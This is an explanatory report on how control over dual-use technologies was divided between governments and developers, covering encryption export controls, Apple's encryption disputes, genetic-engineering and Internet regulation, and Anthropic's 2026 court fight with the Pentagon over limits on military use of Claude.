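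Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing code but would need a licence for most of the programs in electronic form. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court added that national security might justify some restrictions because code also makes machines do things. It did not strike down the old export rules, and it sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new ones.

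Two appeals courts treated source code as speech, but one opinion lost its force as precedent and the other left room for regulation. No court ruled that companies had a right to export strong encryption products.

### How the export controls ended

Late in 1996 President Clinton transferred control of most non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that Commerce at the same time eased the rules for banks and for products with key recovery, a variant of escrow. The government was still trying to trade export permission for access to keys, so it let companies export 56-bit products for up to two years if they promised to develop key recovery.

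By 1998 the 56-bit limit was losing its purpose. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. In September the administration announced that it would largely exempt 56-bit products from the licensing requirement.

In December 1998 the United States also persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, to control mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits. But each country could apply the agreement as it saw fit, and European governments were learning about Echelon, an American-led interception network that targeted commercial communications. A report for the European Parliament led many to suspect that the United States was spying on their companies, which gave them a reason to encourage strong encryption.

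American companies lobbied Congress for a law that would free their encryption exports from controls. Earlier versions of the bill had fallen far short of the votes needed to override a veto. In 1999 a new version cleared all five House committees with jurisdiction. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, the White House announced that it would change the rules itself, which let it give the companies most of what they wanted and keep the power to write the details.

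The rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a one-time government review. They could also sell custom systems to foreign businesses, but needed a licence to sell them to most foreign governments. Equipment for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail. These exceptions preserved some of the controls that mattered most to the NSA, whose main targets were national communication systems.

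Commercial demand and competition were probably the main reasons the government relaxed export controls. Online shopping and banking needed encryption that customers could trust, and American companies could show that they were losing business. A trade survey in 1994 had already counted 394 encryption products made outside the United States, about half of them using DES. As the Internet grew, the companies complained to Congress, which might have acted if the president had not. Vice President Al Gore also needed Silicon Valley's support in the 2000 election. The military had a reason to relax the rules too, because it wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and companies would not build strong encryption into that software if they could not export it.

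The court cases put more pressure on the administration, which risked a Supreme Court ruling that would permanently limit its powers. They probably also explain why the new rules included special provisions for published source code. But they cannot explain why the government allowed the export of finished retail products, which neither appeals court had protected.

PGP showed that the controls could not keep strong encryption from a determined user, but it did much less to put encryption into everyday products because most people found it too difficult to use. Open-source software was a more general problem for officials. If an American operating system came without strong encryption, programmers abroad could add it, and nobody could recall the copies (the same is true of an open-weight AI model).

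The controls achieved one of their aims, which was to delay the loss of intelligence access. Intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that they expected to lose that access in the long run. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, think the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. It also harmed security long afterward. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using export-grade keys left over from the 1990s.

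After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor his colleagues in Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. The NSA had approved looser export controls in 2000 knowing that they would make some messages unreadable, and the attacks had not changed its judgment.

### The NSA after 2000

The NSA still found ways to influence encryption products. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists classified documents. The documents described a programme costing about $250 million a year that, among other things, tried to influence the design of commercial products so that the agency could exploit them.

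Suspicion fell on a federal standard for generating random numbers, which programs use to make keys. Cryptographers had warned in 2007 that whoever chose certain constants in one of its methods might be able to predict the output, and the NSA had supplied those constants. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make this method the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The government's standards agency withdrew the method in 2014.

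Companies could at least see the export licensing rules and argue against them. Customers could not object to a weakness they did not know about, and some of the companies that shipped the method may not have known about it either.

The documents also described large-scale collection of data from American technology companies, which gave those companies a commercial reason to show that they protected their customers. Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centres after newspapers reported that the NSA had been tapping them. In 2014 Apple changed the iPhone's software so that the company could no longer unlock a customer's phone for the police.

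### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered an iPhone owned by the husband's employer but could not unlock it. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses.

On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this protection and let the FBI try passcodes quickly. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. The government stressed that it was asking for help with one phone, whose owner had consented to the search. Apple replied that other prosecutors would want the same software, and that criminals might steal it. It also used the code-as-speech cases to argue that the government could not force its engineers to write a program.

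On 29 February a magistrate judge in New York ruled for Apple in a separate drug case, holding that the All Writs Act did not give him the power to order such help. The California dispute ended without a final ruling. The day before a hearing in March, the government said an outside party might have a way into the phone, and a week later it reported success and dropped its request.

Apple therefore avoided writing the software but did not win a precedent that would protect it next time. The FBI got the data by buying access to a weakness in the phone and did not tell Apple what the weakness was.

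### Britain's order to Apple, 2025–2026

British law gives the government a more direct power. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to change its service so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that the company may not disclose the notice.

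In January 2025 the Home Office served such a notice on Apple concerning iCloud, its online storage service, and especially an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection. This feature keeps the encryption keys for backups, photos and notes on the customer's devices. According to The Record, Apple does not hold the keys, so it cannot read the data even when it receives a valid legal request.

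Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025 and said that it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would. British customers who lose the feature fall back on Apple's standard protection. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* notes that Apple holds the keys under that protection and can answer lawful requests for the same data. Apple kept its promise, but the government still got much of the access to British users' data that it wanted.

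The first notice applied to iCloud users worldwide, according to a tribunal document from August 2025 (Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*). The document relied on assumed facts because the Home Office would not confirm the notice. The notice did not authorize mass surveillance, since the police and intelligence agencies would still have needed warrants for particular people or investigations. But an American company would have had to keep its American customers' data readable at a foreign government's request.

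American politicians objected, and in August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Home Office then issued a second notice, which reportedly covered only British users. American pressure had narrowed the order, but users in Britain still did not have the feature.

Apple challenged both notices at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the first case secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings* quotes the judges as saying a wholly secret hearing would have been "a truly extraordinary step". The tribunal later dismissed that case, and Apple filed a second complaint in July 2026. The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International are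 bringing their own challenge.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had given Apple a notice. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). A government spokesperson responded only that Apple had lawfully helped the police and intelligence agencies for years (The News International, *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*).

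The ruling does not cancel the notice, and Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable in Britain. The tribunal expects to decide in 2027 whether the notice is lawful. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple argues, among other things, that Britain cannot order interception abroad and that the Act does not let ministers dictate which security features a company offers. If Apple wins on the second point, the home secretary would lose much of the power to decide how companies design encrypted services.

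## Genetic engineering and the commercial Internet: deployment left largely to private hands

The US government paid for much of the early research behind genetic engineering and the Internet but, unlike with nuclear energy, did not claim ownership of either. Biologists proposed the first safety rules for their own work in the 1970s. In 1995, the government shut down its national Internet backbone and left private companies to carry the traffic.

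### Scientists propose their own rules

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues joined pieces of DNA from different sources, making what biologists call recombinant DNA, and got bacteria to copy it. Bacteria multiply and spread, so some researchers feared that a laboratory strain carrying, say, genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people.

In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Berg, Baltimore, Cohen and Boyer, published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked other researchers to postpone two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories could not enforce this moratorium, but researchers seem to have observed it.

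About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the experiments. They agreed that most could go ahead if the precautions matched the risk. These precautions were physical containment, which meant safer laboratories, and biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory. Leung notes that biological weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering were not on the agenda, and that the scientists hoped their rules would persuade Congress not to write its own.

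The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar proposals into guidelines. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued them on 23 June 1976, before NIH had finished studying their environmental impact, because he thought it most urgent to let research proceed (National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*). NIH sorted laboratories into four levels, from P1 to P4. A P4 laboratory was physically isolated and kept at low air pressure so that air flowed in, not out. NIH ruled out some experiments for the time being, including any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

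### Why companies were left out

NIH could withdraw grants, but it had no power to regulate people who did not seek them. The first guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explains. Other federal agencies soon agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded, but a company that used only private money could legally ignore them.

Many companies submitted their projects to NIH anyway, because an accident would have been hard to defend in court if they had ignored the accepted standard, and because complying voluntarily weakened the case for a law. Voluntary review also gave NIH some influence over manufacturing. The guidelines limited cultures of recombinant bacteria to 10 litres without special permission, which was enough for most university experiments but far too little for a factory.

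Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than the federal government. Its city council obtained a pause in the riskier work while a citizens' board studied the question. In February 1977 the council allowed the research to resume under standards slightly stricter than NIH's, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. The city's ordinance covered every laboratory in Cambridge, including private ones.

Environmental Law Reporter (1977) found near consensus that Congress would eventually pass a national law on genetic engineering. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license research facilities. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* attacked the proposal as a threat to research that might cure cancer. Leung counts sixteen bills on the subject, none of which passed.

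Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and some took back their earlier warnings, saying they had overstated the danger. Self-interest probably played a part, but the evidence had also changed. New experiments suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut and would be hard to turn into a dangerous germ. Supporters of legislation also disagreed over whether a federal law should stop cities and states from setting stricter rules. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in the autumn of 1977. NIH began relaxing the guidelines the following year, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

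### Patents and the Coordinated Framework

Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, altered a bacterium so it could break down several components of crude oil. The Patent Office refused to patent the organism because it was alive. In June 1980, the Supreme Court ruled for him five to four in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, holding that a living thing could be patented if a person had made it.

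Opponents had asked the Court to consider the dangers of genetic engineering, but the majority replied that Congress should weigh them and that refusing patents would not stop the research. Later that year Congress let universities and small businesses own patents on discoveries they made with federal money. Congress had abolished private patents on nuclear weapons and on producing fissionable material in 1946, but it was now using patents to move publicly funded biology into private companies. Leung reports that annual biotechnology patents rose from 1,831 in 1982 to 4,864 in 1993.

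The companies still needed to know which agency would regulate their products. In 1984 a federal judge stopped a University of California field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost, because NIH had approved it without an adequate environmental review. Two years later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined the company Advanced Genetic Sciences for injecting similar bacteria into trees on its roof without permission.

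The White House science office issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology in June 1986. The office concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate, and that agencies should judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, not by whether it was genetically engineered. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture would regulate plants that might become pests, and the EPA would regulate pesticides and many microbes. Officials wanted to protect health and the environment without putting a young American industry at a disadvantage.

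Some developers of genetically engineered products had much more freedom than others. A company could not sell a genetically engineered medicine until the FDA had approved it. In 1992, the FDA announced that most foods from engineered plants did not need approval before sale, though it encouraged developers to consult the agency.

### Tighter rules for dangerous pathogens

The government treated the most dangerous germs differently. A 1996 law made laboratories register before transferring pathogens and toxins on an official list of "select agents". In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and injured seventeen. Congress then barred certain people from having the listed agents and required every laboratory that held them to register. These rules apply to private companies as well as grant holders, and violators can go to prison.

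The FBI concluded that the sender in the anthrax attack was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the government's biodefence laboratory, so the attack was not a failure of private self-regulation. Federal spending on biodefence nevertheless rose from $685 million in 2001 to more than $8 billion in 2009, which increased the number of people working with such germs.

The government continued to rely mostly on its power as a funder to control research that might make a germ more dangerous. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board asked journals to leave out details, then changed its mind, and both teams' papers appeared in 2012. The government paused funding for some experiments of this kind in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017.

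In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, until his science office wrote a new policy. He also asked for a strategy to cover research without federal funding, including proposals for new laws where the government lacked authority. NIH had left such research uncovered in 1976. In 2026 a private laboratory that takes no federal money must still follow the select agent rules, but most of the additional limits on experiments are conditions of federal grants.

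### The government retires its own network

The Internet grew out of ARPANET, a Defense Department network that linked research computers. In 1986 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, opened a second network, NSFNET, to connect five supercomputing centres. Its high-speed backbone soon carried traffic between regional networks across the country. Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, ran the backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI. According to Kesan (2001), the programme cost NSF more than $200 million, and other public spending on networking probably exceeded $2 billion.

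NSF restricted the backbone to research and education. Lexis, a legal database, could use it to serve law students, for example, but not Apple's lawyers. NSF expected this to encourage companies to build their own networks, and several did. In 1991 they began connecting those networks to one another so that business traffic could avoid the government's backbone.

NSF's contractors wanted to sell network access to businesses too. In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI set up a non-profit company, ANS, which ran the government backbone and sold commercial access over the same equipment. Competitors complained that a public contract gave ANS an unfair advantage. After congressional hearings, a 1992 law let NSF allow commercial traffic if that traffic made the network more useful for research and education.

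*Privatizing the Internet* (2010) describes the conflicting demands NSF faced. Some scientists hoped to keep the network academic, Al Gore and other politicians hoped to expand it into a larger national network for research and education, and companies hoped to sell network services. NSF published a draft plan in 1992 and received more than 240 pages of comments, many from firms worried that a few winners would get all the work. The final plan replaced the single backbone with competing commercial ones, which would exchange traffic at four access points. Regional networks would buy service from the companies, at first with help from NSF grants.

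According to Merit's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019), NSF wanted to stop operating a network and concentrate on advanced research. Its networking director, Stephen Wolff, also argued that business customers would lower the price for universities. NSF shut down the backbone on 30 April 1995 and ended its support for the access points the following year. There was little public opposition. One senator had proposed reserving part of the country's network capacity for non-commercial use, but telecommunications companies and most politicians rejected the idea.

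### Section 230 and the 1997 Framework

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a customer's defamatory post because it screened its message boards. A service that screened nothing might have been safer from lawsuits, which gave companies a reason to ignore harmful material. Two members of the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 to remove that incentive. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts, and protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

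In the same act, Congress also made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online or display it where they could see it. The Supreme Court struck down most of those provisions in June 1997 on free-speech grounds. Online speech was therefore lightly regulated partly because the Court prevented Congress from doing more.

Days later, on 1 July 1997, President Clinton released the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which eighteen federal agencies had prepared under his adviser Ira Magaziner. The White House argued that although the government had helped to finance the Internet, "the private sector must continue to lead". It gave several reasons:

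- Competition would bring innovation, more services and lower prices.
- The technology was changing so fast that rules would probably be out of date by the time they took effect.
- Regulations written for telephones and broadcasting might not suit a decentralized network.
- Other governments were already considering taxes, licences and limits on content, and an early American position might discourage them.

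Magaziner called the Framework a government commitment not to act, according to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter. But the White House also promised to prosecute online fraud and strengthen copyright, and it kept its export controls on strong encryption. It warned that it would reconsider its approach to privacy if companies failed to protect their customers' data.

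### The powers the government kept

"Deferred" describes the government's attitude to many business decisions, but in both fields it kept powers that developers could not refuse.

| Field | Power | Effect on private developers |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | Drug approval | No sale until the FDA accepts the evidence of safety and effectiveness |
| Genetic engineering | Environmental permits | No field release of many organisms without approval |
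| Genetic engineering | Select agent rules | No possession of listed pathogens without registration |
| Internet | Wiretap law | Networks must be able to carry out lawful wiretaps |
| Internet | Foreign-intelligence orders | Companies must hand over certain customers' communications, often in secret |
| Internet | Criminal and copyright law | Section 230 gives no protection from federal prosecution or copyright claims |
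| Internet | Antitrust law | Officials can block mergers or attach conditions |

Drug approval was the most important of these powers in genetic engineering. Private companies could decide which medicines to develop, but they needed the government's approval to sell them. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978. It was free to choose the project and license it to the drug company Eli Lilly, but Lilly could not sell the insulin until the FDA approved it in 1982.

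Internet companies could release almost anything without permission, but the government gained considerable access to what passed through their systems. A 1994 law required telephone companies to design their networks so that police could carry out court-approved wiretaps. Congress exempted "information services", but in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the requirement to broadband providers and Internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network.

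Intelligence agencies could also secretly compel Internet companies to hand over data. When Yahoo challenged an order to provide foreign targets' communications without individual warrants, the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in a secret court in 2008 and complied, and the public learned of its role years later.

The government also kept formal oversight of the Internet's central directory of names and addresses until 2016. In 1998 it gave the daily work to ICANN, a private non-profit, under a contract with the Commerce Department.

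### Did deference let harms grow?

The strongest examples of harm come from section 230. In 1995 someone posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts mocking the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received a flood of abuse and threats. An appeals court held in 1997 that section 230 barred him from suing the company for its slow response, even though he had told it that the posts were false.

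In 2016 another court used section 230 to dismiss a suit against Backpage, a classified-advertising site. The plaintiffs were women whom traffickers had sold through the site when they were minors. Congress narrowed the protection for such cases in 2018. Federal agents seized the site a few days before the president signed the new law, so the government already had the power to act but had been slow to use it. Meanwhile, section 230 had blocked the victims' own suit.

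Privacy is a fairer test of the Framework. Congress passed a law on children's data in 1998, but for the next 25 years it passed no general privacy law covering adults. During that time, companies built an advertising business on detailed records of what people did online. The White House had promised to step in if self-regulation failed, but it set no deadline and no standard for judging failure.

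Kesan complains instead that the way NSF privatized the backbone led to too little competition. A few large companies soon carried much of the traffic. In 1998 American and European regulators made MCI sell its Internet business before it could merge with its rival WorldCom.

Genetic engineering has a better record on the danger that first worried the scientists, since no recombinant bacterium is known to have escaped from a laboratory and caused an epidemic. There have been smaller failures, such as in 2000, when engineered corn that the EPA had approved only for animal feed turned up in taco shells, although health officials confirmed no allergic reactions. More seriously, Asilomar neglected deliberate misuse, so the government had to add security rules after laboratories and companies had already spread the techniques around the world.

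Defenders of deference reply that it produced the industries. Kende (2015), in *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, writes that when NSF stepped back, market forces took over and commercial use exploded. But traffic on the government's backbone was already growing by about 11% a month in 1992, and public money had paid for Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular. NSF did have to lift its ban on ordinary business traffic, or companies would have needed a separate Internet. This supports privatizing the network more than it supports the full breadth of section 230. From 2000, European law also protected companies that hosted other people's material, but only if they removed illegal material once they knew about it. American companies grew much larger, though they also had a bigger home market and more venture capital.

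The biotechnology industry's revenue rose from about $8 billion in 1993 to $20 billion in 1999. Much of that money came from medicines, which companies could not sell without government approval. Patents and public research therefore explain the industry's growth better than freedom from regulation does.

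## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the limits on military use

The simplest way for a developer to control how its technology is used is to refuse a customer. Google refused the US military in 2018 and suffered no official penalty. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its Claude models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. One federal court struck down the first designation, and another upheld the second.

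### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. Google supplied some of the image-recognition tools. Employees who learned of the contract objected that the tools could help the military choose whom to kill. In April 2018 several thousand of them signed a letter saying Google should not be in "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

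In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, and on surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It left itself free to do other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

Some officials criticized the company, but the government took no action against it. Other firms, including Palantir, took over the work, and Maven became a regular military system.

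Google reversed its policy in February 2025, when it deleted the passage that listed weapons and surveillance among the things it would not pursue. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead AI development. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. That December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for AI tools.

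### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic wanted to do military work, but on certain conditions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides dispute little of it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and their July 2025 agreement was to run for two years.

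The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a human decision.

These limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. After handing over the finished model, Anthropic could not see what the military asked it, change the model or switch it off. SpaceX, by contrast, can disconnect a Starlink terminal during a battle.

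In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits in e-mails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

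According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the military could ask for an exception by calling the company in real time. He took this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no other evidence of such a demand. Anthropic could fairly call this an offer to relax its rules, but a commander who had to call a supplier for permission might still see it as an approval role.

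### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government too. Or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

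Amodei rejected these terms in a public statement on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to them. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

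Hegseth signed the formal determination afterwards, on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael also sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

The Pentagon never carried out its DPA threat, so no court has ruled on what the Act lets the government demand of an AI company. Title I, the part on compulsory contracts, covers services as well as goods, so the government would have had a good argument that it could order Anthropic to keep supplying the Claude Gov models it already sold and to serve the military before other customers. Wilfully disobeying such an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

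It is much less clear that the president could have deleted Anthropic's two prohibitions. The Act gives him no express power to rewrite a seller's conditions. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could have argued that the prohibitions were such terms, since it had applied them to the military from the beginning. The government could have answered that terms of sale cover matters like price and delivery, and that a supplier cannot use them to decide how the military uses what it buys.

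The Pentagon would have found it harder to defend a demand for a different model than a demand to delete a contract clause. Deleting a clause does not change Claude, but if Claude refused certain tasks because of its training, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic to train a new version. The same regulations let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could also have made the argument Apple made in 2016, that the government may not force engineers to write code they object to.

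The government also could not have used the Act to take Claude's trained parameters. Congress included a power to requisition property in the 1950 law but let that power lapse in 1953.

The other practical weakness was Hegseth's own statement that he had many vendors to choose from. If the government could easily buy elsewhere, it would have trouble showing that it had to compel Anthropic.

### OpenAI's terms

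Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It said it had kept the same two limits as Anthropic and added a third, on automated high-stakes decisions. But it accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful" formula and wrote its limits largely in terms of existing law and policy. A few days later, after widespread criticism, OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance. It has published only excerpts of the contract.

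| Term | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement, from the published excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Broad military use, minus two prohibitions that apply even if the use is lawful | All lawful purposes, subject to stated limits |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | At first, compliance with existing surveillance law; after the amendment, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies |
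| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare with current models | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate prohibition in the dispute | No automation of decisions that the same rules reserve for a human |
| Control after delivery | None; Anthropic could not see or alter the military's use | Cloud service only, with OpenAI's own safety software and security-cleared staff involved |

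The two companies differ most on weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. Outside lawyers doubted that the published wording achieved this.

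The amended wording on surveillance comes close to what Anthropic had wanted. It may go further in one respect, because it names commercially bought data, which agencies can often obtain without a warrant. Much still depends on the word "intentional", since a search aimed at foreigners can also collect a great deal of information about Americans.

OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic had. A company that runs its model in the cloud with its own filters can block a forbidden request, whereas Anthropic could only have sued if it had discovered one. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". That description was unfair as applied to the technical safeguards, which could prevent some forbidden uses, though the public cannot check how well they work.

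The Pentagon could accept OpenAI's limits more easily because they mostly repeated rules the government had written. OpenAI said publicly that the Pentagon should not have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Two statutes with different definitions

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The first, now numbered 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern that a global electronics industry left military networks open to attack. Anthropic challenged Hegseth's use of it in a federal district court in California. The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A supplier must challenge an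 exclusion under it directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In the 2010 law, Congress defined a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. In the 2018 law, it replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "otherwise subvert" with "otherwise manipulate", and both changes helped the government.

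The 2010 law requires the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he considered. The 2018 law normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion takes effect.

### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on most points on 27 August. She read the 2010 definition as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term, and in her view that did not make it an adversary or a likely saboteur.

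The Pentagon's evidence was mainly a four-page memo dated 2 March, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic answered with sworn statements that it had no access to the models once the military had them, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested every new version before approving it. The government offered nothing to contradict this. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden faults, a risk Lin thought applied to many defence software suppliers.

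She also found serious procedural errors. Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered less intrusive measures, and his letters to Congress did not discuss any. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

On the First Amendment, Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance". Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the rising risk. Lin thought the government's other conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, since Hegseth had considered using the DPA on Anthropic days before calling it a danger,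 and Michael had kept negotiating with it.

That last inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A government can distrust a supplier it badly needs, and the need makes the distrust more worrying. Michael's "very close" e-mail is harder to explain, because he sent it two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat.

Lin also held that the government had violated due process by punishing Anthropic without telling it the allegations or letting it reply. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company lawfully and buy from someone else.

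### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit had already shown the government more sympathy by refusing to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

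On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk that the statute covered (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

The majority's reading of "otherwise manipulate" decided much of the case. The judges took the phrase to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which made a supplier's motive irrelevant, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The phrase could therefore cover Anthropic even if it had no secret way into the Pentagon's systems. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could itself constrain military operations, even though the company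 had no access to the model afterwards.

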